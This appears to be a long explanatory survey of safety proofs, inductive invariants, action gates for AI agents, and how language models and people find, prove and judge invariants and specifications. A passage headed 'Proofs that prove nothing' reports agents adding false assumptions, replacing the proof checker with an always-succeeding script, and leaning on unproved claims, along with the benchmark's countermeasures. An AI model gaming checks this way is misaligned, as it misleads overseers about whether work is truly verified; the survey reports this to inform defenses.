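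A monitor can record some violations that it cannot prevent. For example, "nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping the system, because the clock keeps running. It can enforce a limit of ten system steps. Liveness properties and claims that compare several runs need other methods.

### Linking the record to the present state

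A history variable lets us express a property as a condition on states, but that condition may not be inductive. Suppose the bank enforces the payment cap with a separate variable, `allowance`, which starts at 1,000. A transfer of `v` goes through only if `v ≤ allowance`, and it reduces `allowance` by `v`. No rule now reads `spent`, so `spent` is a history variable in the strict sense.

The claim spent ≤ 1,000 is true, but the preservation check fails from the state spent = 950, allowance = 1,000, because a transfer of 100 can go through. No run reaches this state, since the allowance would have fallen to 50 by then. The missing clause is spent + allowance = 1,000. Each transfer adds v to spent and subtracts v from allowance, so the sum stays the same. The bank's rule also keeps allowance ≥ 0, and these two clauses together imply spent ≤ 1,000.

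Recording more would not have supplied the missing clause. If h listed every transfer, the proof would still have to show that the listed transfers plus the allowance add up to 1,000. The clause also depends on how the system works. If an administrator can top up the allowance, a top-up from a reachable state breaks the clause, and the assistant can exceed the cap.

Lamport and Merz use an averaging system to show how easily people overlook a linking clause. The system receives integers and, after each one, outputs the average of all the integers so far. One version stores their count and sum, and another stores the whole list. To show that the second version matches the first, the mapping computes the count and sum from the list, leaving out any input the system has not yet processed.

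Lamport and Merz warn that many readers will wrongly convince themselves that the output step passes the check. The check includes a state in which the list contains "rdy", the marker showing that the system is ready for input, and the sum of such a list is unspecified. No run reaches this state, and their invariant excludes it by requiring every item in the list to be an integer. Another clause requires an input waiting for an answer to be the last item in the list.

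The invariant in their June 2020 version also has a clause that is false in a reachable state. It requires the latest output to be an integer, but in their example run the inputs 3 and −2 produce an average of 1/2. The rest of the proof doesn't need this clause, so deleting it solves the problem.

A record can also be wrong because the model leaves something out. Schneider's rule about messages works only if the automaton recognises every way of sending one, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Similarly, `spent` is the true total only if every way of paying updates it. If the assistant can also charge a stored card and the model treats this as a different kind of step, all three checks may pass while the real total exceeds the cap.

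### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray studies *gates* for AI agents whose actions cannot be undone. A gate sees each proposed action before it happens and can allow it, block it or replace it with another. Ray requires that the actions that go through never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. If all the proposals comply, the gate must let every one through unchanged.

The gate's memory consists of a finite set of modes, a fixed number of stored data values, and counters, possibly one per recipient. Ray's first theorem shows that, for any policy that permits at least one run, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and a machine with this kind of memory can tell acceptable histories from violations.

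If such a machine exists, the gate can run it and block any action that would take it into a violating state. The condition "the machine is not in a violating state" is then inductive, because the gate blocks every step that would break it. Nobody has to find clauses that link the machine's memory to the rest of the system, because the gate doesn't depend on the system behaving well. The disadvantage is that the gate may block a plan that is already partly carried out. An agent that needs eleven transfers of 100 will have the last one blocked after the first ten have gone out.

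Other policies are impossible to enforce, such as "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". An agent that pays and then confirms complies with this policy, so the gate must allow the payment. But the gate has to allow or block the payment before it can detect whether a confirmation follows. If none ever does, the agent has violated the policy and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

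The general proof uses the same idea. If a policy is not a safety property, there is a violating run in which, at every step, the proposals so far could still be the start of a compliant run. The gate must therefore allow each proposal, and so it allows the whole violating run. A monitor that could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy, but Ray's gate cannot delay actions.

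The theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to any factual questions in the policy. A gate can add up payments itself, but another of Ray's example rules forbids the assistant from emailing personal information to people not on an approved list. An automatic judge has to interpret a message to decide whether it contains personal information, and it can get this wrong, so the theorem's guarantee covers this rule only when the judge is right.

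### Analysing a policy before using it

A policy that can never block anything is probably a mistake, so people who write policies may also want to check for this. Ray proves that no algorithm can do so for every policy, because a policy with counters like those of a counter machine can simulate one and treat halting as the violation. A gate can still enforce such a policy, because it only has to follow the simulation one action at a time.

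Payment caps don't need counters that go down. Ray defines a class of policies in which counters never decrease and a rule may compare a counter, or the counter plus the proposed amount, only with a fixed number. For this class, an algorithm can decide whether a violation is possible, using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the policy.

With a cap of 1,000, the algorithm needs to distinguish only 1,002 cases, the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and "over 1,000", because a total that passes the cap can never come back down. It also needs to examine only one recipient, however many the assistant may pay. Each recipient has a separate total and no rule compares them, so if a run breaks the cap for one recipient, the payments to that recipient alone would break it too.

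The class covers caps for each recipient, limits on the number of actions, rules that require a login before access, and the rule against sending after revocation. It also covers daily caps if a trusted clock labels each payment with the date, because each day then gets its own counter and no counter has to return to zero. It doesn't cover a cap on payments minus refunds, because a refund would reduce the total. Recording payments and refunds in two rising counters would require a rule that compares them, which the class forbids. The difference between two rising counters can go down as well as up, so comparing them can bring back the undecidable case.

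### Small losses that add up

Suppose a rule allows each step to reduce a fund's value by up to 0.1%. After 1,000 steps that each lose 0.1%, the fund has 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ of its original value, or about 37%. Every step passes the check because the rule compares the new value only with the previous one.

To limit the total loss, the state must include the original value or the loss so far. If the fund may lose at most 5% overall, the invariant is that its value is at least 95% of the original, and the step rule forbids any loss that would take the value below that level. The fund can then lose 0.1% at most fifty-one times.

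The permitted loss can instead be divided in advance, allowing at most 0.005% per step for 1,000 steps. This doesn't require storing the original value, but the state must include a count of the steps, because the total loss could exceed the limit if the run continued past 1,000. This rule also forbids a single loss of 1%, even if the fund loses nothing else.

Small probabilities of error add up in the same way. Suppose a judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others. If an agent attempts a violation at each of H steps, the probability that the judge misses at least one is 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ, according to Ray. For β = 0.1% and H = 1,000, this is about 63%. If each step has only a 1% chance of being a violation, the probability falls to about 1%.

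Ray sets the permitted miss rate at each step to δ/H to keep the probability of a miss over the whole run within a limit δ. This works even if the errors are not independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The gate can detect a loss of money but not a violation it has missed, so the state cannot include a count of missed violations, only the amount of permitted risk used so far.

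Dividing the risk among many steps requires a lot of data. A 5% limit over 1,000 steps allows a miss rate of 0.005% per step. Ray's method sets the judge's threshold using known violations, and for this rate it needs at least 19,999 of them. With fewer, it blocks every action. A 5% limit on a single action needs only 19, but Ray's main test had too few violations even for that, so the method blocked every action for all 23 judges. Setting the threshold from complete runs instead of single actions avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps, provided the runs are representative of those the gate will later check.

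## How well language models find and prove invariants

A safety proof for a real system involves writing the transition model, finding an inductive invariant, and proving that the invariant passes the three checks. Language models can now do a good deal of each task, but their scores are hard to compare because many tests give the model the result of one task and measure only the next.

### What the work takes by hand

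Microsoft's IronFleet project verified two distributed systems in 2015, a replication service based on the Paxos protocol and a data store spread over several machines. Developing the method and applying it to both systems took about 3.7 person-years. The systems had about 5,100 lines of code and needed about 39,000 lines of proof.

Woos, Wilcox and colleagues, in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016), describe the first safety proof for a working implementation of Raft. The proof needed 90 invariants and 50,000 lines for 530 lines of code. The team began with a proof on paper and translated it into Coq, a proof assistant. They eventually got stuck on a detail that the paper proof had missed, changed the plan, and reworked every proof that the change had broken. These repairs took most of the effort. During the proof of the first invariant, a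 change of plan required updating nearly every line written so far.

One of the properties is that Raft never has two leaders in the same term, a numbered period that begins with an election. The proof uses history variables to record every vote each node has ever cast, though a running node needs to remember only its vote in the current term. Each leader has votes from a majority of nodes, and any two majorities share a node. Since no node votes for two candidates in one term, two leaders in the same term must be the same node.

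Later tools, such as Kondo (2024) and Basilisk (2025), derive some of the clauses automatically, but Cao and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that finding the invariant for a distributed protocol often takes an expert weeks or months.

### Loop invariants

Finding an invariant for a single loop in a small program is much easier. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) collects some earlier results. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, found correct invariants for 50.5% of 106 C programs with a basic prompt and 15 attempts. The figure rose to 84.9% when researchers added common invariant patterns to the prompt, reused parts of earlier candidates and passed on the verifier's error messages. On another set of 133 C programs, called Code2Inv, a neural network trained for the task solved 80%. By January 2026, reasoning models combined with solvers had solved all 133.

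While testing their tool LimICE with the model DeepSeek V3.2, Fan and colleagues found redundant programs, trivial programs and factual errors in some of these benchmarks. The corrected benchmarks were slightly harder. Researchers have also moved on to harder loops. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses 460 ordinary C programs and 50 with non-linear properties, which can involve multiplying one variable by another.

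### One bad state at a time

An invariant for a distributed protocol has to cover any number of nodes and messages, and it usually needs several clauses that depend on each other. Cao and colleagues built IC3Syn, a tool that runs IC3 on protocols written in TLA+ and uses a language model to generate these clauses a few at a time. IC3 normally generalises from a bad state by shortening a list of literals. A TLA+ state contains sets and functions and has no natural list of literals, so IC3Syn gets a clause from the language model instead.

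For each bad state, the search goes through these steps:

1. As in ordinary IC3, a solver works backwards from a violation to a state with no predecessor in the frame before.
2. IC3Syn looks for a suitable clause among those it has already collected. If it finds one, it doesn't call the language model.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives the protocol, the current bad states, and a record of which earlier clauses proved true or false. It proposes 10 to 15 new clauses.
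4. A model checker goes through the reachable states of a small version of the protocol and discards any clause that is false in one of them.
5. A solver checks that a clause is true at the start and inductive relative to the frame. Only then does the clause enter the frame.

If none of the proposals works, IC3Syn collects more bad states and shows them to the model together, so the model can look for what they have in common. As a last resort, the tool excludes exactly the states it has found. Given enough time, the search will therefore end for a small, finite version of the protocol, even if the model never helps.

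Cao and colleagues tested IC3Syn on 29 protocols. They also ran four older tools and asked Claude Opus 4.6, the model IC3Syn uses, to write whole invariants without IC3Syn. Claude received a counterexample after each failed check and tried again. Every method had ten minutes per protocol, or two hours for the two hardest.

| Method | Protocols solved | Time for two-phase commit |
|---|---|---|
| IC3Syn with Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 29 | 171 seconds |
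| IC3Syn with Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model | 27 of 29 | 209 seconds |
| IC3PO | 26 of 29 | 2 seconds |
| Endive | 24 of 28 | 30 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6, whole invariants | 23 of 29 | Ran out of time |
| SWISS | 17 of 29 | 6 seconds |
| DistAI | 13 of 29 | 6 seconds |

IC3PO was faster than IC3Syn on all 26 protocols it solved, often taking a second or two where IC3Syn took a minute or more. A language model adds little for protocols that suit IC3PO. But IC3PO needs the protocol to be modeled in a restricted logic, and Endive needs an expert to choose the basic facts.

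Asking Claude for the whole invariant was also quick when it worked. Of the 23 protocols Claude solved this way, it solved 20 in under 25 seconds and 19 faster than IC3Syn did. The decomposition made a difference on the other six protocols. Gemini 3 Flash solved four of them when used inside IC3Syn, although Claude, a stronger model, had failed on them alone.

The hardest of the 29 protocols changes the set of servers in a MongoDB database while they keep running. The property to prove is that each term has at most one primary, MongoDB's name for a leader. IC3Syn took 75 minutes and found 15 clauses besides the property. Eight are simple conditions on single servers, for example that a primary's configuration dates from its current term. Four relate pairs of servers.

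The last three clauses, which concern quorums, were the hardest to find. One requires that, for any two servers s and t, every quorum in s's configuration includes a server whose term is at least as high as t's or whose configuration is newer than s's. This prevents a whole quorum from falling behind and electing a second primary. A bad state shows only a few servers with particular numbers, and the language model has to infer the general rule from such examples. After the search, an automatic pass removed eight of the 15 clauses because later clauses had made them unnecessary.

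IC3Syn checks only small versions of a protocol, so Cao and colleagues used TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, to confirm that all 29 invariants hold for any number of nodes. Language-model agents did most of this work too. The proof for the MongoDB protocol is more than 3,000 lines long, none of them written by a person.

Claude may have seen some of the answers in training. Most of the 29 protocols come from a published collection, and in 2021 *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* gave a hand-written invariant for a related MongoDB protocol. Having seen such answers could have helped Claude with or without IC3Syn, so it doesn't explain why the decomposition helped.

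### Forty-four failed attempts

Claude failed on six protocols when it wrote whole invariants. One was two-phase commit, in which a coordinator tells every node to commit or abort. Claude made 44 attempts at this protocol before its time ran out. Each candidate invariant had 13 to 26 clauses, and many of the clauses were correct.

The candidates kept failing because they also contained clauses that were too strong. A common one was that if an abort order has been issued, not every node voted yes, but a crash can make this false. Claude received a counterexample to the whole candidate that didn't identify the faulty clause, so Claude alternated between similar versions without making progress.

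IC3Syn gave Claude the much smaller problem of excluding individual bad states. In the first, one node has an abort order while the abort flag is still false. Claude proposed 15 clauses to exclude it, and IC3Syn chose "either every node has an abort order or none has", which is true because the coordinator sends the order to all nodes in one step.

This clause doesn't mention the flag, so it still allows a state in which every node has an abort order and the flag is false. Later rounds had to exclude such states. Five of the seven rounds needed only clauses that IC3Syn had already collected, so it called Claude just twice. The search produced 11 clauses, and the final pass reduced them to eight.

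Claude could still propose clauses that were too strong, but they did little harm because the model checker tested each clause separately and discarded any that was false in a reachable state. The checker also recorded that state, and the next request to Claude included it.

### Proving an invariant someone else has found

Once an invariant is known, somebody still has to prove that every step preserves it, and automatic solvers often can't do this unaided. In *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (April 2026), William Schultz, who helped develop Endive, reported an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. His earlier research had produced a 12-clause candidate invariant for an abstract version of Raft, but TLAPS could not verify the clauses automatically.

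Schultz gave Claude the invariant and basic instructions for running TLAPS, then asked for a proof of each clause in turn. Claude had to show that every kind of step in the protocol preserves the clause, in enough detail for TLAPS to confirm each part. Claude took no more than about 30 to 40 minutes per clause, with little or no human help. In Schultz's experience, a capable master's or PhD student would have needed months.

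The finished file had about 1,720 lines, up from 296. TLAPS divided the proofs into 2,559 small obligations and confirmed them all. Claude rarely succeeded on the first attempt. It needed between two and nine attempts for each of the seven clauses where the number was recorded.

These proofs cover only preservation. Schultz's results table marks the initiation check as "N/A". That check is usually the easiest of the three, but a complete proof needs it. Sufficiency takes no extra work, since the safety property is one of the 12 clauses.

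Schultz's main caveat is that Raft is one of the best-known protocols of its kind, and the web has a lot of material on it, including formal proofs in other languages, such as the one by Woos and colleagues. Schultz still found the result impressive, because even an experienced engineer would struggle to turn that material into a correct TLAPS proof. For practical engineering, though, Schultz often prefers checking a finite version of a protocol, which is easier to repeat after the design changes.

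### Finding and proving together

In May 2026, Cao and colleagues wrote that proof-writing agents could not yet discover the invariants their proofs needed, but newer models sometimes can. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on 70 properties of 12 systems and protocols. The agents received a TLA+ model, the property, and tools for checking their work, but no invariant or proof outline. They could succeed by producing either a proof that TLAPS accepts or a run that violates the property.

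GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of the 70 properties in at least one of three runs. GPT-6 Astra proved 30, GPT-5.6 Terra 15 and GPT-6 Luna 7. All four did best at the highest reasoning effort, and Terra and Luna proved nothing at the lower settings.

The 70 properties are deliberately hard. Cheng and colleagues had retired the easier problems from the benchmark, most of them because frontier models had proved them. The retired problems include two-phase commit and several versions of Paxos. But 15 of Sol's 31 successes concern one protocol, FLASH, which keeps the memory caches of a multiprocessor consistent. Sol therefore proved nearly half of the properties, but this doesn't mean it could handle nearly half of the 12 systems.

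One problem the agent solved was to prove that etcd, a widely used database, never has two Raft leaders in the same term. The agent strengthened this property with two clauses: every leader has votes from a quorum, and each node votes for at most one candidate in a term. The property then follows by the argument Woos and colleagues used in 2016.

Sol did not prove that etcd's servers agree on committed log entries, or that those entries survive. Woos and colleagues had proved that the nodes in their own implementation never disagree about committed entries, but it lacked some practical features, such as changing the set of servers.

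Recent models score much higher on other tests. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated TLA+ models into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and then gave eleven language models 40 properties to prove. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proved all 40, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proved none.

These 40 properties were easier in one important way, because Strelbytska and colleagues selected them from properties that an Opus model had already proved in their earlier search. That search found proofs for 3,094 of the 5,160 properties in one set of translations. The remaining 2,066 may include both false properties and true ones that are hard to prove. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their system can't reliably tell the two apart.

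The same uncertainty lets an agent easily avoid a hard proof by claiming that the property is false. In their search for proofs, Strelbytska and colleagues used a second agent to review such claims. In one case, the reviewer rejected the supposed counterexample, and the first agent then proved the property.

### Why proofs remain unfinished

About 70% of the failures that Cheng and colleagues analysed were incomplete proofs, in which the agent had not found a strong enough invariant or had proved some useful facts without connecting them to the property. In another 26%, the agent passed the whole property to an automatic solver without dividing it into smaller claims, often after its own proof had stalled. Syntax errors and invalid counterexamples were rare.

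A different choice of invariant can make a proof much shorter. ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed systems, should have at most one active leader in each epoch (ZooKeeper's name for a leader's term). The model of ZooKeeper also describes message queues, snapshots and several ways of bringing a server's log up to date. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote clauses about many of these details and produced about 13,000 lines of intermediate proofs, but it reached its limit of two million output tokens without proving the property.

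GPT-6 Astra left out most of this detail. A recorded vote and certain acknowledgements still on the network both mean that a server supports a particular leader. Astra's main clause treats them the same way, so one argument could cover many kinds of step. Astra proved this property and a related one about leaders recorded at different times. GPT-6.1 Sol proved neither, although it did slightly better than Astra overall.

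In another case, Astra found a promising approach but could not complete the proof. The task was to show that a method for running database transactions concurrently gives a result that running them one at a time, in some order, could also give. Astra defined a number that increases along every dependency between transactions, which rules out cycles. It proved the supporting facts but then gave the solver the entire preservation check as one query. The query was too large because committing a transaction can force others to abort and can change the locks, the history and the warning flags. Astra kept submitting it without splitting it up.

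Agents can manage much larger proofs when people organise the work. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which many Claude Code agents worked in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. The project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq), 32 times as many as the 2016 Raft proof, though agents may just write longer proofs than people do. The researchers didn't need to read most of it, because Rocq checks whether the parts fit together and establish the main theorem. They did watch how long the checking took, since slow proofs delay all later work.

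Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, report that an agent designed a new protocol for keeping copies of a service consistent, implemented it, and proved a model of it safe in the proof language Lean. This took about 24 hours and cost about $199. The agent had a lot of help, including definitions of safety, reference models and a library of proofs. Lean checked the model, not the running program, and the proof doesn't show that requests eventually finish. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that human experts are still essential before, during and after an agent's search for a protocol.

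### Proofs that prove nothing

A proof checker lets us use an invariant without trusting the language model that found it, but only if the agent can't change the problem or the checker. Cheng and colleagues saw agents try both. One agent added a false assumption to the model of ZooKeeper, from which anything could be proved. Another replaced the proof checker with a short script that always reported success. A third proved its property from a claim that preservation holds, but never proved that claim.

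Cheng and colleagues prevent this by making the model and the property read-only, rejecting new assumptions, and requiring a proof of every supporting claim. They also run the final check on a clean machine with an unmodified copy of TLAPS.

These precautions don't help if the property itself is trivial. *TLA-Prover* (2026) warns that a model checker will accept "true" as an invariant. It holds in every state of every system, so it passes the initiation and preservation checks without ruling anything out. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) therefore counts such trivial passes separately from meaningful ones.

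### Writing the transition model

A correct proof about a formal model is of little use if the model doesn't match the real system. SysMoBench, a benchmark that predates the latest language models, tests whether a language model can write a formal model of a real system from its source code. The eleven systems range from a simple lock to etcd's implementation of Raft. To check accuracy, the benchmark splits recordings of the real system into single steps. For each step, it starts the formal model in the state before the step, applies the same action, and checks whether the model can reach the state that followed.

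According to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (July 2026), leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax in this benchmark but averaged only about 46% on matching the real system and 41% on satisfying invariants written by experts. They tended to describe the protocol as textbooks present it rather than as the programmers had built it. This mistake is easy to miss because a description of the textbook protocol can look right to someone who knows the protocol well.

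Language models also had difficulty when they started from a description in ordinary language. *TLA-Prover*, from June 2026, reports that fewer than one in ten attempts by a language model without special training produced TLA+ that a model checker accepted. Since then, agents have taken on more of this work. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that generates TLA+ models and invariants from the code of real systems. Cheng and colleagues used the tool's models of etcd and another Raft implementation in their benchmark.

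Trying to prove a property can also expose mistakes in models that people have already tested. Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in specifications while preparing their benchmark. An agent discovered one of them in MongoDB's model of distributed transactions. Each transaction should read the database as it was at a single moment, but the model allowed one transaction to use two routers with different timestamps. Earlier model checking had missed the error because it used only one router.

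## How well people find invariants and judge formal conditions

A solver can often check whether every step preserves a proposed clause, but someone still has to think of the clause and judge whether the formal property matches what people want. In experiments, people with no training in verification have found invariants for short programs while software checked their suggestions. They have done much worse at working out unaided what a formal condition allows.

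### Looking for patterns in a table of numbers

InvGame, a 2018 puzzle game, collects loop invariants from players who don't know they are supplying them. Players look for patterns in rows of numbers. According to UC San Diego's *PB Proof Games*, each row contains the values of a program's variables on one pass through a loop, so every pattern is a candidate invariant, and a solver checks which candidates are correct. Bounov's *Toward Gamification and Crowdsourcing of Software Verification* reports that the game needs only high-school algebra and that non-experts playing it outperformed leading verification tools.

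InvGame hides both the program and the claim to be proved. To test whether players would do better if they could see them, Walter and colleagues built two games in 2019, a code game and a table game that works like InvGame.

The table game accepts a condition if it is true in every row, is not true automatically, and does not follow from conditions the player has already entered. A player finishes a level by proving the claim or by getting any six conditions accepted.

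These rules reward many conditions that are useless in a proof. For the multiplication loop, the game accepts conditions that just happen to hold in the one run it shows, such as n = 6. A player can also enter cnt ≥ −2, then cnt ≥ −1, then cnt ≥ 0. The game accepts all three because none follows from the earlier ones, although the last implies the other two. A player can finish the level with six entries like these.

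Other conditions are true on every run but not inductive. One is res ≤ n·m, which means the running total never exceeds the right answer. The preservation check fails at the unreachable state n = 2, m = 3, cnt = 0, res = 6, because the next pass raises res to 8. This state could help a player notice the missing equation, res = n·cnt. But the table game hides the loop, so it can't give players feedback about what a step preserves.

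An earlier game, StormBound, turned program values into runes and magic symbols. In a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Aaron Tomb on crowd-sourced formal verification*, Tomb said players had found some useful conditions but missed others that a complete proof would need. The designers planned to show players more about what the proof was for.

### Showing players the program

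The code game shows players the program and the claim, and lets them run the program on inputs they choose. A theorem prover finds a state that satisfies all the player's inductive conditions but violates the claim when the loop stops. The player then proposes a condition to exclude that state.

If the proposal is false in a reachable state, the game shows a run that violates it. If the proposal seems true but isn't yet inductive, the game sets it aside and rechecks it after the player has found more conditions. The player can also ask for a counterexample to induction. A level ends only when the conditions prove the claim, so useless conditions don't help the player finish it.

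Walter and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked for programming experience. They offered each person one of the two games, with a tutorial, one easy level, two medium levels and two hard levels.

| | Table game | Code game |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that at least one player proved | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Further programs proved by combining several players' conditions | 2 | 0 |
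| People who finished at least one level, out of those who agreed to take part | 51.5% | 16.4% |

One of the 12 programs was the tutorial, which a video had already shown players how to solve. Players of the code game also proved all four programs that InvGame's original players had failed to prove. For four programs, at least one player proved the claim alone in the code game, but no player did in the table game. For the other eight, the average proportion of players who succeeded was more than twice as high in the code game.

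These success rates include only people who finished at least one level. More than half of those assigned to the code game never opened a level, and the players who finished one reported more programming experience than those who did so in the table game. Walter and colleagues therefore compared players with similar experience. Code-game players still did better among intermediate, advanced and professional programmers, but not significantly among novices. This comparison can't correct for differences in patience. Showing the code seems to help people who can program and are willing to persist, but the experiment doesn't show that it produces more proofs per person recruited.

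### Judging conditions without a checker

Players of the code game could leave the checking to a theorem prover. *Understanding User Understanding*, a 2012 paper by Staats, Hong and colleagues, reports a study in which 30 students at two South Korean universities checked conditions themselves. Each student received a Java program on paper, with 84 to 127 conditions that a tool called Daikon had inferred from test runs. Between 17% and 35% of the conditions were false. The students could mark each condition as correct or incorrect, or leave it blank if they were unsure.

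On average, the students misjudged between 26.1% and 58.6% of the false conditions and between 9.1% and 31.7% of the true ones, depending on the university and the program. The highest error rate for false conditions was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Neither the students' grades nor their experience explained who did well, and the size of the program didn't explain much either.

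Time may have been part of the problem, since the students had only about 24 to 42 seconds per condition. In an earlier experiment by Nimmer and Ernst, the 33 participants could usually remove Daikon's false conditions easily, but they had a program that checked the conditions automatically. The checker is a likely reason for the better result, though the two experiments differed in other ways too.

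Staats and colleagues asked the students only whether each condition was true of the program. To judge whether it was inductive, the students would also have had to consider unreachable states.

### Does the specification guarantee a win?

A *formal specification* states exactly, in a logical language, what a system must do. Robotics researchers often recommend such specifications, saying that people can read them and predict what the robot will do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this kind of claim about temporal logic, a family of languages for statements about time. No paper had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

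Siu and colleagues tested it on 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Each question showed the starting positions and a specification that restricted blue's movements. Participants answered 30 questions each, choosing from three options:

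- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Participants scored 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random would give a score of about 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would give an expected score of 50%, which is higher than the participants' average.

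The participants approved specifications too readily. More often than not, they judged valid specifications correctly but misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Such a plan shows only that blue can win, and the participants had to judge whether blue could ever lose.

Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to accuracy. Those familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Questions presented the specification as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their scores.

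### Making people construct examples

If people approve a specification after imagining one good plan, making them check it more carefully might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested this with 55 people and a similar game, in which one blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near any red players.

Two of the three groups had to draw example runs before answering, and the third did not. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three runs that satisfied it and won, or to call it invalid, one run that satisfied it and lost. For one of the two groups that drew runs, software checked whether each run satisfied the specification.

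People whose runs were checked scored 67% on average, those whose runs were not checked scored 66%, and those who drew no runs scored 62%. The differences were not significant, and drawing runs roughly doubled the time people took. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a real gain of ten percentage points.

Drawing examples can show that a specification is invalid, since one losing run is enough, but three winning runs don't prove that it is valid. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn runs that satisfied it, so they could follow its rules and still miss a losing run.

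The overall average was 65%, compared with 45% the year before, but the two scores are not directly comparable.

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 55 |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| Answer options | Three | Two: valid or invalid |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score and standard deviation | 45% ± 20% | 65% ± 15% |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |

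Participants scored about 12 points above random guessing in the first study and 15 points above it in the second. The 2024 average also excludes eight people who gave up and four who did a separate think-aloud exercise. The second study did not reproduce the tendency to approve, since whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy.

Both studies used short tasks that were new to the participants, and neither asked anyone to judge an inductive invariant. Hurley and colleagues used rules for winning that were exact enough for a computer to apply, as stand-ins for human intentions that are harder to write down, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. A person may have to judge whether such intentions are met, because no exact rule exists for a computer to check.

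### Misreading "always" and "until"

Some errors come from the formal language itself. Two researchers at Brown University attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This led to *Little Tricky Logic*, in which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues study how people misunderstand LTL.

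LTL adds a few words to ordinary logic, including "always", "eventually" and "until". Greenman and colleagues developed their questions in a first round of surveys, then asked three groups to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The participants included students taking a course in applied logic and researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods.

| Wrong answers | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
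|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and the most common mistake was to leave out "always". This can remove nearly all of a safety property's content, because an LTL condition with no temporal operator applies only to the first state of a run. For the counter that starts at 0, "x ≠ 7" without "always" is true even if x becomes 7 at the next step.

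Many people also misread "until". In LTL, "the red light is on until the green light is on" requires the green light to come on eventually. About half of the students in the 2021 group thought red could stay on forever. Another mistake was assuming that red must go off when green comes on, which LTL doesn't require.

Greenman and colleagues also gave people a single run and asked whether it satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although people again had more trouble recognising runs that broke the formula. Checking one run is easier than deciding whether every permitted run is acceptable.

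The version of LTL used in the course had an operator named "after", which refers only to the next state. Some students gave the word its everyday meaning, so the instructors renamed the operator "next_state". Later answers suggest that this reduced the confusion.

### Reviewing specifications written by language models

Language models can now write both specifications and proofs, leaving people to review them. Recent experiments mostly measure whether reviewers like the result. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people made 120 assessments of specifications that Claude and Llama models had written from food-safety regulations. The specifications were in Gherkin, a structured form of English for describing how software should behave. Reviewers rated them highly, including for completeness, but also commented on missing clauses and invented details.

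In *SpecSyn* (2026), programmers rated how well formal specifications for 14 functions captured what the code was meant to do, without knowing where each specification came from. Specifications written by the SpecSyn tool, which uses a language model, scored about as well as the reference specifications. The study included no planted errors, so the ratings can't show how many faulty specifications the programmers would have approved.

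Automatic tests can catch some faults in a specification without a reader's judgment. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) used such tests to screen specifications for a set of programming problems. Language models wrote a passing specification for 36.0% of the problems, compared with 30.5% for human authors. The models' figure combines results from several models, so no single model necessarily did better than people. The models and the people tended to succeed on different problems.

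Faulty code can pass verification if a model derives the specification from that code. Suppose a payment program should reject any total above 1,000 but mistakenly allows totals up to 10,000. If the model copies the higher limit into the specification, the program satisfies it and the proof succeeds. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this problem by giving models a written requirement and code that may be wrong. A specification that follows the requirement should accept correct code and reject the faulty version, so testing a specification against both can reveal a copied mistake.

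### Helping people test a specification

To help people judge specifications, Siu and colleagues suggest that software show several and ask which one is valid, since people asked about a single specification tend to approve it. They also suggest showing example runs alongside the specification.

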